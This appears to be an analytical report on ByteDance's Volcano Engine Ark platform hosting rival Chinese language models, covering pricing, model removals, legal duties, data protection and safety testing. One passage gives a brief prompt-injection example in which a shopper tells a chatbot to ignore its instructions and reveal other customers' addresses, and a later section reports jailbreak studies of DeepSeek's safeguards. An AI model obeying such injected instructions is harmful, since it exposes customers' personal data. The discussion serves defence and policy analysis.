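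Half of the ten arrived within six days. GLM-5.3 reached Ark on the day Zhipu released it to its own subscribers, which Volcano Engine could hardly have managed without Zhipu's help beforehand. Kimi K3.1 Pro also seems to have involved cooperation, since Alibaba did not have its own copy running until 5 November. Kimi K3 took nearly eight weeks, although it reached the Agent Plan by 1 September. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as DeepSeek's R1, which may explain part of the delay.

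ByteDance had a good reason to offer its rivals' models at first, because a subscription with only the Doubao models it had then would have been harder to sell. Tan Dai, Volcano Engine's president, told Cheng that ByteDance had "truly earned a seat at the table in coding" with Doubao-Seed-2.1, released in June 2026. But Volcano Engine added seven more outside models between August and October, so it evidently still saw a benefit in offering them.

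Volcano Engine also removes models quickly. MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi K2.6 lasted about four months, and GLM-5.2 was gone by 31 August, 17 days after its successor arrived. Volcano Engine also dropped three older Doubao models in August. It removed Kimi K2.7 Code and MiniMax-M3 on 4 November, and a week later it announced that it would remove Kimi K3 but gave no date.

MiniMax now has no model in either subscription. It released M3.1 Flash on 19 October, the same day jia.je noted that Volcano Engine had begun retiring M3. Alibaba's cloud offered the new model by 22 October, using MiniMax's own deployment, but Volcano Engine had not added it to its plans a month later, for unknown reasons.

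In late November the Coding Plan had 13 models: four each from ByteDance and DeepSeek, three from Moonshot and two from Zhipu.

### Whether the hosted copy behaves like the original

A model's behaviour depends partly on settings that the host controls. When Kimi K3.1 Pro became available on Ark, its answers were limited to 128,000 tokens. Four days later Volcano Engine raised the limit to 1,024,000. Few people will ever need an answer that long, but the change shows that a host can limit a model's answers more than necessary.

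Reasoning settings can differ too. Users cannot turn off GLM-5.3's reasoning on Ark or in the copy that Zhipu runs on Alibaba's cloud, but they can in the copy that Alibaba runs itself. A developer who tests Alibaba's copy with reasoning off may get quite different results from someone who uses GLM-5.3 on Ark.

Version names can make it harder to compare Ark's models with the developers' own. DeepSeek's service moved to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October, and Volcano Engine upgraded its copy to "version 261101" on 6 November. That number looks like a date, 1 November 2026, and probably marks Ark's own release, so customers can't tell from it whether the weights are the ones DeepSeek introduced in October. Ark also sells an "Economy" version of V4.1-Flash, which Volcano Engine says has the same weights and capability but costs less and answers slightly more slowly.

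Tencent and Alibaba tell customers more about who runs a model than Ark does. Tencent labels some DeepSeek models "Official direct-supply" and sells them alongside copies without that label. Alibaba lists the Kimi models it runs itself separately from those Moonshot runs. A copy run by the developer is the safer choice for customers who want the original model. Ark customers can check a model by giving the same programming tasks to Ark and to the developer's own service several times, then comparing how many pass their tests. This comparison means little with Auto, because Ark chooses the model for each request. In late October, Ark began sending some Auto requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a larger share at night.

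### Who keeps the subscriber

Until 12 February 2026, Zhipu's cheapest coding subscription cost 40 yuan a month, the same as Volcano Engine's. Zhipu then raised the price to 49 yuan and cut the quota by a third. By November it cost 118 yuan. The price for foreign customers, who know the company as Z.ai, rose from $10 to $18 in April. Cheng's interviewer told Tan that Z.ai had raised prices three times because demand exceeded supply, and Tan replied that a company with a good model "can make more money".

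These increases suggest that Ark is not taking most of Zhipu's own subscribers, since a company losing customers to a 40-yuan rival would be unlikely to almost triple its price. Zhipu seems to have had more customers than it could serve. Moonshot was in a similar position in the summer of 2026, when it gave priority to existing subscribers because it was short of computing power. A host with plenty of chips can serve people whom either company would otherwise turn away.

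Zhipu's plan is also better value for heavy users of its model. Its cheapest tier provides 10,000 points a week, and the GLM-5.3 request from the earlier example uses about 14.5 of them at peak hours. That allows about 2,770 requests in four weeks, or twice as many outside peak hours. Each yuan therefore buys between 23 and 47 requests from Zhipu, compared with 14 from the cheapest Agent Plan. Ark has a lower entry price and a choice of models, so programmers who use GLM only now and then, or who like to compare models, are more likely to choose it.

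The developers' bigger risk is losing direct contact with customers. A subscriber can replace GLM with Kimi by changing a model name, and Volcano Engine can remove either one. When it dropped MiniMax-M3, the model's users could switch to another company's model at no extra charge, but to stay with MiniMax they needed a second subscription costing at least 49 yuan a month. Most would probably switch, and MiniMax would lose users it had never been able to contact.

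Volcano Engine doesn't have a very strong hold on these customers either. Tan said customers who use models only to speed up coding are easy to lose, but they stay when a model becomes part of their core systems. Claude Code works with any service that accepts Anthropic's format, so its users can leave Ark by changing little more than the key and address.

### The other clouds' subscriptions

Several Chinese clouds copied or matched the 40-yuan plan in 2026. Baidu and JD.com offered the same prices and request limits. Alibaba's plan at first included only its own Qwen models, but had added GLM and Kimi by 21 February. Tencent started its plan on 8 March, and *2026年最新 Coding Plan 选购指南* (2026), a buying guide from watermelonwater.tech, later listed it as sold out.

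Most of these plans have since stalled. Alibaba Cloud's *Coding plan overview* states that the company stopped selling its cheap tier on 20 March and ended renewals on 13 April. The 200-yuan tier remains, but its GLM and Kimi models are several versions old. Baidu announced in October that it had stopped updating the models in its plan, and Tencent's plan offers only automatic model selection. All three companies sell newer subscriptions that measure usage in tokens or credits. Alibaba Cloud's *token plan personal overview* lists one at 39 yuan a month.

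The likely reason is that the cost of a request varies too much to suit a fixed price. Some newer models accept a million tokens at once, so one request may cost the host hundreds of times as much as another. Volcano Engine has kept its request-based plan up to date by raising the deduction for expensive models, and it offers the Agent Plan to people who want to pay by volume.

### Ark's size, and the share of outside models

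Volcano Engine said in June 2026 that customers were using 180 trillion tokens a day through its model services, 50% more than at the end of 2025. This figure probably covers only Doubao models and excludes GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek usage on Ark, although Cheng presents it as the total for all the services. Volcano Engine also said the figure was more than 1,500 times the level of two years earlier, and 180 trillion divided by 1,500 is 120 billion, exactly ByteDance's count for Doubao alone in May 2024.

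Tan told Cheng that token revenue was now the most important measure. He also said that Seedance accounted for more than half of the model business and did almost half of its business abroad. Seedance's foreign sales alone may therefore make up about a quarter of the model business. Volcano Engine serves foreign customers through a sister brand, BytePlus.

That leaves less than half for everything else, including Doubao's language models and the outside ones. Cheng's interviewer had heard that the year's revenue target was 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion), but Tan would not confirm it. If the figure is right and Seedance's share holds, all the language models would bring in less than 7.5 billion yuan, and the outside models only part of that.

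## Who answers for the safety, content and data of a hosted model

A business that offers a hosted model to the public has legal duties for what the model writes. Volcano Engine's *Generative AI Security White Paper* (2025) divides these duties between the company and its customers for four products: rented servers, its machine learning platform, Ark and the Doubao models. Customers who rent servers are responsible for nearly everything that runs on them. With Doubao, Volcano Engine shares responsibility for the model's safety and compliance. The paper's charts have no column for other companies' models, so Ark customers who use them have to work out their responsibilities from a few remarks about "third-party models".

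### The rules for hosts and their customers

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in effect since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China but not tools that a company uses only internally. A provider is responsible for the content its service generates. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, by 李 and 徐, lists chat groups, short videos and mini-programs (small apps that run inside apps such as WeChat) among the services that could do this. A shop's chatbot in a mini-program could therefore fall under the rule.

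Filing a generative AI service is separate from filing an algorithm and more demanding, because the company also submits evidence about its training data and the safety of its model's answers. A business that only calls a model that has already been filed can usually register with the local cyberspace office instead, which is simpler.

The rules also distinguish a service provider, which offers the service to users, from a technical supporter, which supplies the technology behind it. Volcano Engine filed as a technical supporter, according to the white paper. A retailer that builds a public chatbot on Ark is the service provider, and may need to file or register in its own name. The Interim Measures still cover Volcano Engine, because they also count companies that offer generative AI through a programming interface as providers. The definition does not specify how much responsibility a host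 has for a model that another company developed.

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers training data, models and safety measures, and how to assess them. Volcano Engine based its safety questions for Doubao on this standard. According to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), China probably cannot enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

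### One chatbot on two models

Suppose a retailer builds a chatbot on Doubao to answer questions about late parcels, and later switches to Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The retailer has to change little more than the model name in its code, but its duties change more than that.

| Duty | With Doubao | With GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Filing the model | Volcano Engine has done it | The retailer should check |
| Filing or registering the chatbot | Retailer | Retailer, which may have to report the switch |
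| Moderating answers | Volcano Engine, with extra checks by the retailer in special cases | Retailer, as its business requires |
| Labelling AI content | Retailer, with Ark's tools | Retailer, with Ark's tools |
| Original training data | Volcano Engine | Not assigned |
| Fine-tuning data | Retailer | Retailer |

The white paper says in one passage that all the large models Volcano Engine provides to customers have filings, but the chart for Ark mentions only Doubao, so it is unclear whether outside models have them. The retailer should therefore ask for GLM-5.3's filing number before it switches. It may also have to update its own paperwork, since 李 and 徐 note that providers have to file changes as well as new algorithms. Ark's automatic routing would complicate this, because the retailer might not know in advance which model will answer a shopper.

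Moderation changes the most. During the last stage of Doubao's training, Volcano Engine sorts risky questions into three groups. Doubao should give a stock reply to prohibited questions, give an approved official answer to high-risk ones, and add cautious wording that promotes approved values when answering borderline ones. Volcano Engine tests the model again before release, inspects it regularly after that, and steps up its content review around sensitive dates. The retailer still needs its own checks if it fine-tunes Doubao or serves children.

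With GLM, Volcano Engine expects the retailer to add whatever moderation its business needs. The retailer can write its own filters or buy Volcano Engine's firewall for AI applications. If a shopper tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions and list other customers' addresses, the firewall should catch either the shopper's message or the addresses in the chatbot's reply. It also checks for hateful, violent and sexual material.

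Since September 2025, companies that offer AI-generated content to the public have had to add visible labels, as well as hidden ones in the file's metadata, whichever model they use. Volcano Engine checks the sources of Doubao's training data against another national standard, and customers who fine-tune a model are responsible for the examples they add. The white paper's charts don't list anyone as responsible for the data on which Zhipu or Moonshot originally trained its models.

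For the safety of models on Ark, the white paper refers customers to clause 3.7.3 of the platform's special terms. A note beside the reference, partly illegible in the scan in circulation, appears to summarise the clause. As far as the note is legible, Volcano Engine runs baseline safety tests but does not guarantee a model's safety, and users have to assess the risks of the content themselves. It is unclear whether this applies to every outside model or only to open-weight ones. The white paper offers no warranty and gives the signed agreement priority, so customers need to read the contract itself.

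Other Chinese clouds limit their responsibility in similar ways. Huawei Cloud's *MaaS Service Agreement History Version*, an earlier version of its terms, made customers responsible for the security of models from the outside suppliers they chose. Alibaba Cloud leaves disputes over a third-party model entirely to that third party. Tencent Cloud's *AI Service Terms* (2026), which apply to its international service, make customers fully responsible for all consequences of their use.

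Developers do the same on their own platforms. MiniMax's *最终用户许可协议（EULA）* describes the company as merely a neutral provider of technical services. A customer with a complaint could therefore find that both the host and the developer have limited their liability.

The customer can in turn pass some of the responsibility on to others. For example, according to the terms for Tesla's Chinese voice assistant, which may not involve Ark, Tesla binds its outside AI suppliers by contract on security and data use, and holds car owners responsible for what they enter.

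### How Ark protects weights and conversations

Volcano Engine promises much more about secrecy than about the content of outside models. It uses a system it calls secure mutual-trust computing to protect customers' prompts from being read and the weights of closed models from being copied. Several of Ark's suppliers in 2023 developed closed models.

1. The customer's program sends its request over an encrypted connection. Inside Volcano Engine's network, the machines at both ends of each connection have to prove their identity.
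2. If the customer has turned on a second, free layer of encryption, only the sandbox can decrypt the prompt. The sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the model runs.
3. The model writes its answer there. Security software blocks dangerous system commands and stops different tasks from contacting each other. Requests to outside services have to pass through a proxy that checks them.
4. Ark returns the answer through the encrypted connection. When the task ends, it destroys the sandbox and erases the temporary files.

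Ark also keeps audit logs of sandbox logins, outside connections, escape attempts, blocked commands and uses of encryption keys. Volcano Engine's engineers need approval to enter a sandbox for maintenance, and the company records their screens.

Customers who fine-tune a model can also keep the encryption keys themselves, so that Ark can decrypt the training examples and the finished model only with their permission, which they can withdraw at any time. Holding the keys does not necessarily allow them to take the fine-tuned model elsewhere, because Volcano Engine describes it as the shared property of the model's developer and the customer who supplied the data.

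The other option is confidential inference, which runs the model on hardware that isolates it from the rest of the machine. According to Volcano Engine, neither the cloud company nor the model's developer can then read the prompts and answers.

| Protection | Mainly for | What the customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transfer | Customer | Its own end of the connection |
| Sandbox | Developer and customer | Events that appear in Ark's logs |
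| Customer-held keys | Customer | Uses of the key, in an independent log |
| Audit logs | Customer | The entries, but not whether any are missing |
| Confidential hardware | Developer and customer | A report on the hardware and software |

Customers largely have to trust Volcano Engine about the standard sandbox and data deletion. An independent key log offers better evidence, because customers can compare it with Ark's. With confidential inference, Ark goes further and supplies a report that customers can download and verify offline. A valid report can show that particular software was running on genuine protected hardware, but not that the software has no flaws. It would help customers establish whether the hosted weights match the original only if the check included the weights.

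Keeping the weights secret has no value for an open-weight model such as R1, but it matters to a developer that wants to sell through Ark without publishing its model. The protection also gives Ark something to offer a bank that would otherwise run an open-weight model on its own machines.

### What zero retention leaves out

Volcano Engine promises that Ark will not keep conversations from its inference service without the customer's authorisation. If the customer authorises collection, Ark replaces identifying details with codes and encrypts the data, but it can later restore the details. This data still counts as personal information under Volcano Engine's data protection agreement, which was updated in February 2025.

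The agreement makes the retailer responsible for deciding why and how Ark processes its shoppers' data. Before sending names and addresses to Ark, the retailer must confirm it has a legal basis and assess the effect on shoppers' privacy. Volcano Engine may not use the data for profiling, advertising or developing new products unless the retailer's instructions cover this or the user gives separate consent. If the police ask for data, Volcano Engine first refers them to the retailer, but it will hand the data over if the law requires it.

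Preview versions of Volcano Engine's products may have weaker protection, and the agreement advises customers not to use them for trade secrets or personal information. A retailer testing a preview feature should therefore use made-up parcel numbers and addresses.

OpenAI gives free tokens to organisations that share the prompts and answers from their projects. Sharing is off by default, and account owners can limit it to selected projects. Customers with zero data retention cannot take part, whereas Volcano Engine's promise of zero retention contains an exception for data that customers authorise it to collect. A retailer that accepted OpenAI's offer would be sharing its shoppers' conversations, which it might have no right to do.

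### Who should test the models

Encryption does not stop a model from giving dangerous instructions. Two days before Ark announced its DeepSeek service, Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that DeepSeek's safeguards had failed every time researchers tried to get round them. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Ark also sells, were weak against requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

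No independent safety test is known for any outside model as served on Ark. Ark's copies may be safer than the originals if Volcano Engine filters their answers, or less safe if a developer's own service has filters that Ark lacks. Volcano Engine's certificates do not show which is the case. For example, the one it obtained in February 2025 for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers the company's procedures, not the answers of a particular model.

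There are good reasons to leave some of the moderation to customers. A retailer knows whether children use its chatbot and can restrict it to questions about orders. A security company may need a model to discuss cyberattacks in detail, but filters designed for a shop would block that. To moderate strictly, the host might also have to inspect conversations that customers have paid to keep private.

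But few customers can judge the model itself. More than 1.1 million businesses and individuals were using Ark by June 2026, according to Huanqiu, and most of them surely have no specialists who could test a model for advice on biological weapons. Volcano Engine already has a set of safety questions and a team that tests Doubao by attacking it. It could run the same tests once on GLM and Kimi and publish the results alongside each model's filing number. The retailer would still have to test how its own chatbot handles children, refunds and other people's addresses.

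The current division of duties also gives ByteDance an advantage over the companies whose models it hosts. A retailer that chooses Doubao gets much of its moderation with the model, but would have to build or buy that moderation if it chose GLM. This hardly matters to a programmer working alone, but for a public chatbot the extra work could easily cost more than the difference in token prices.
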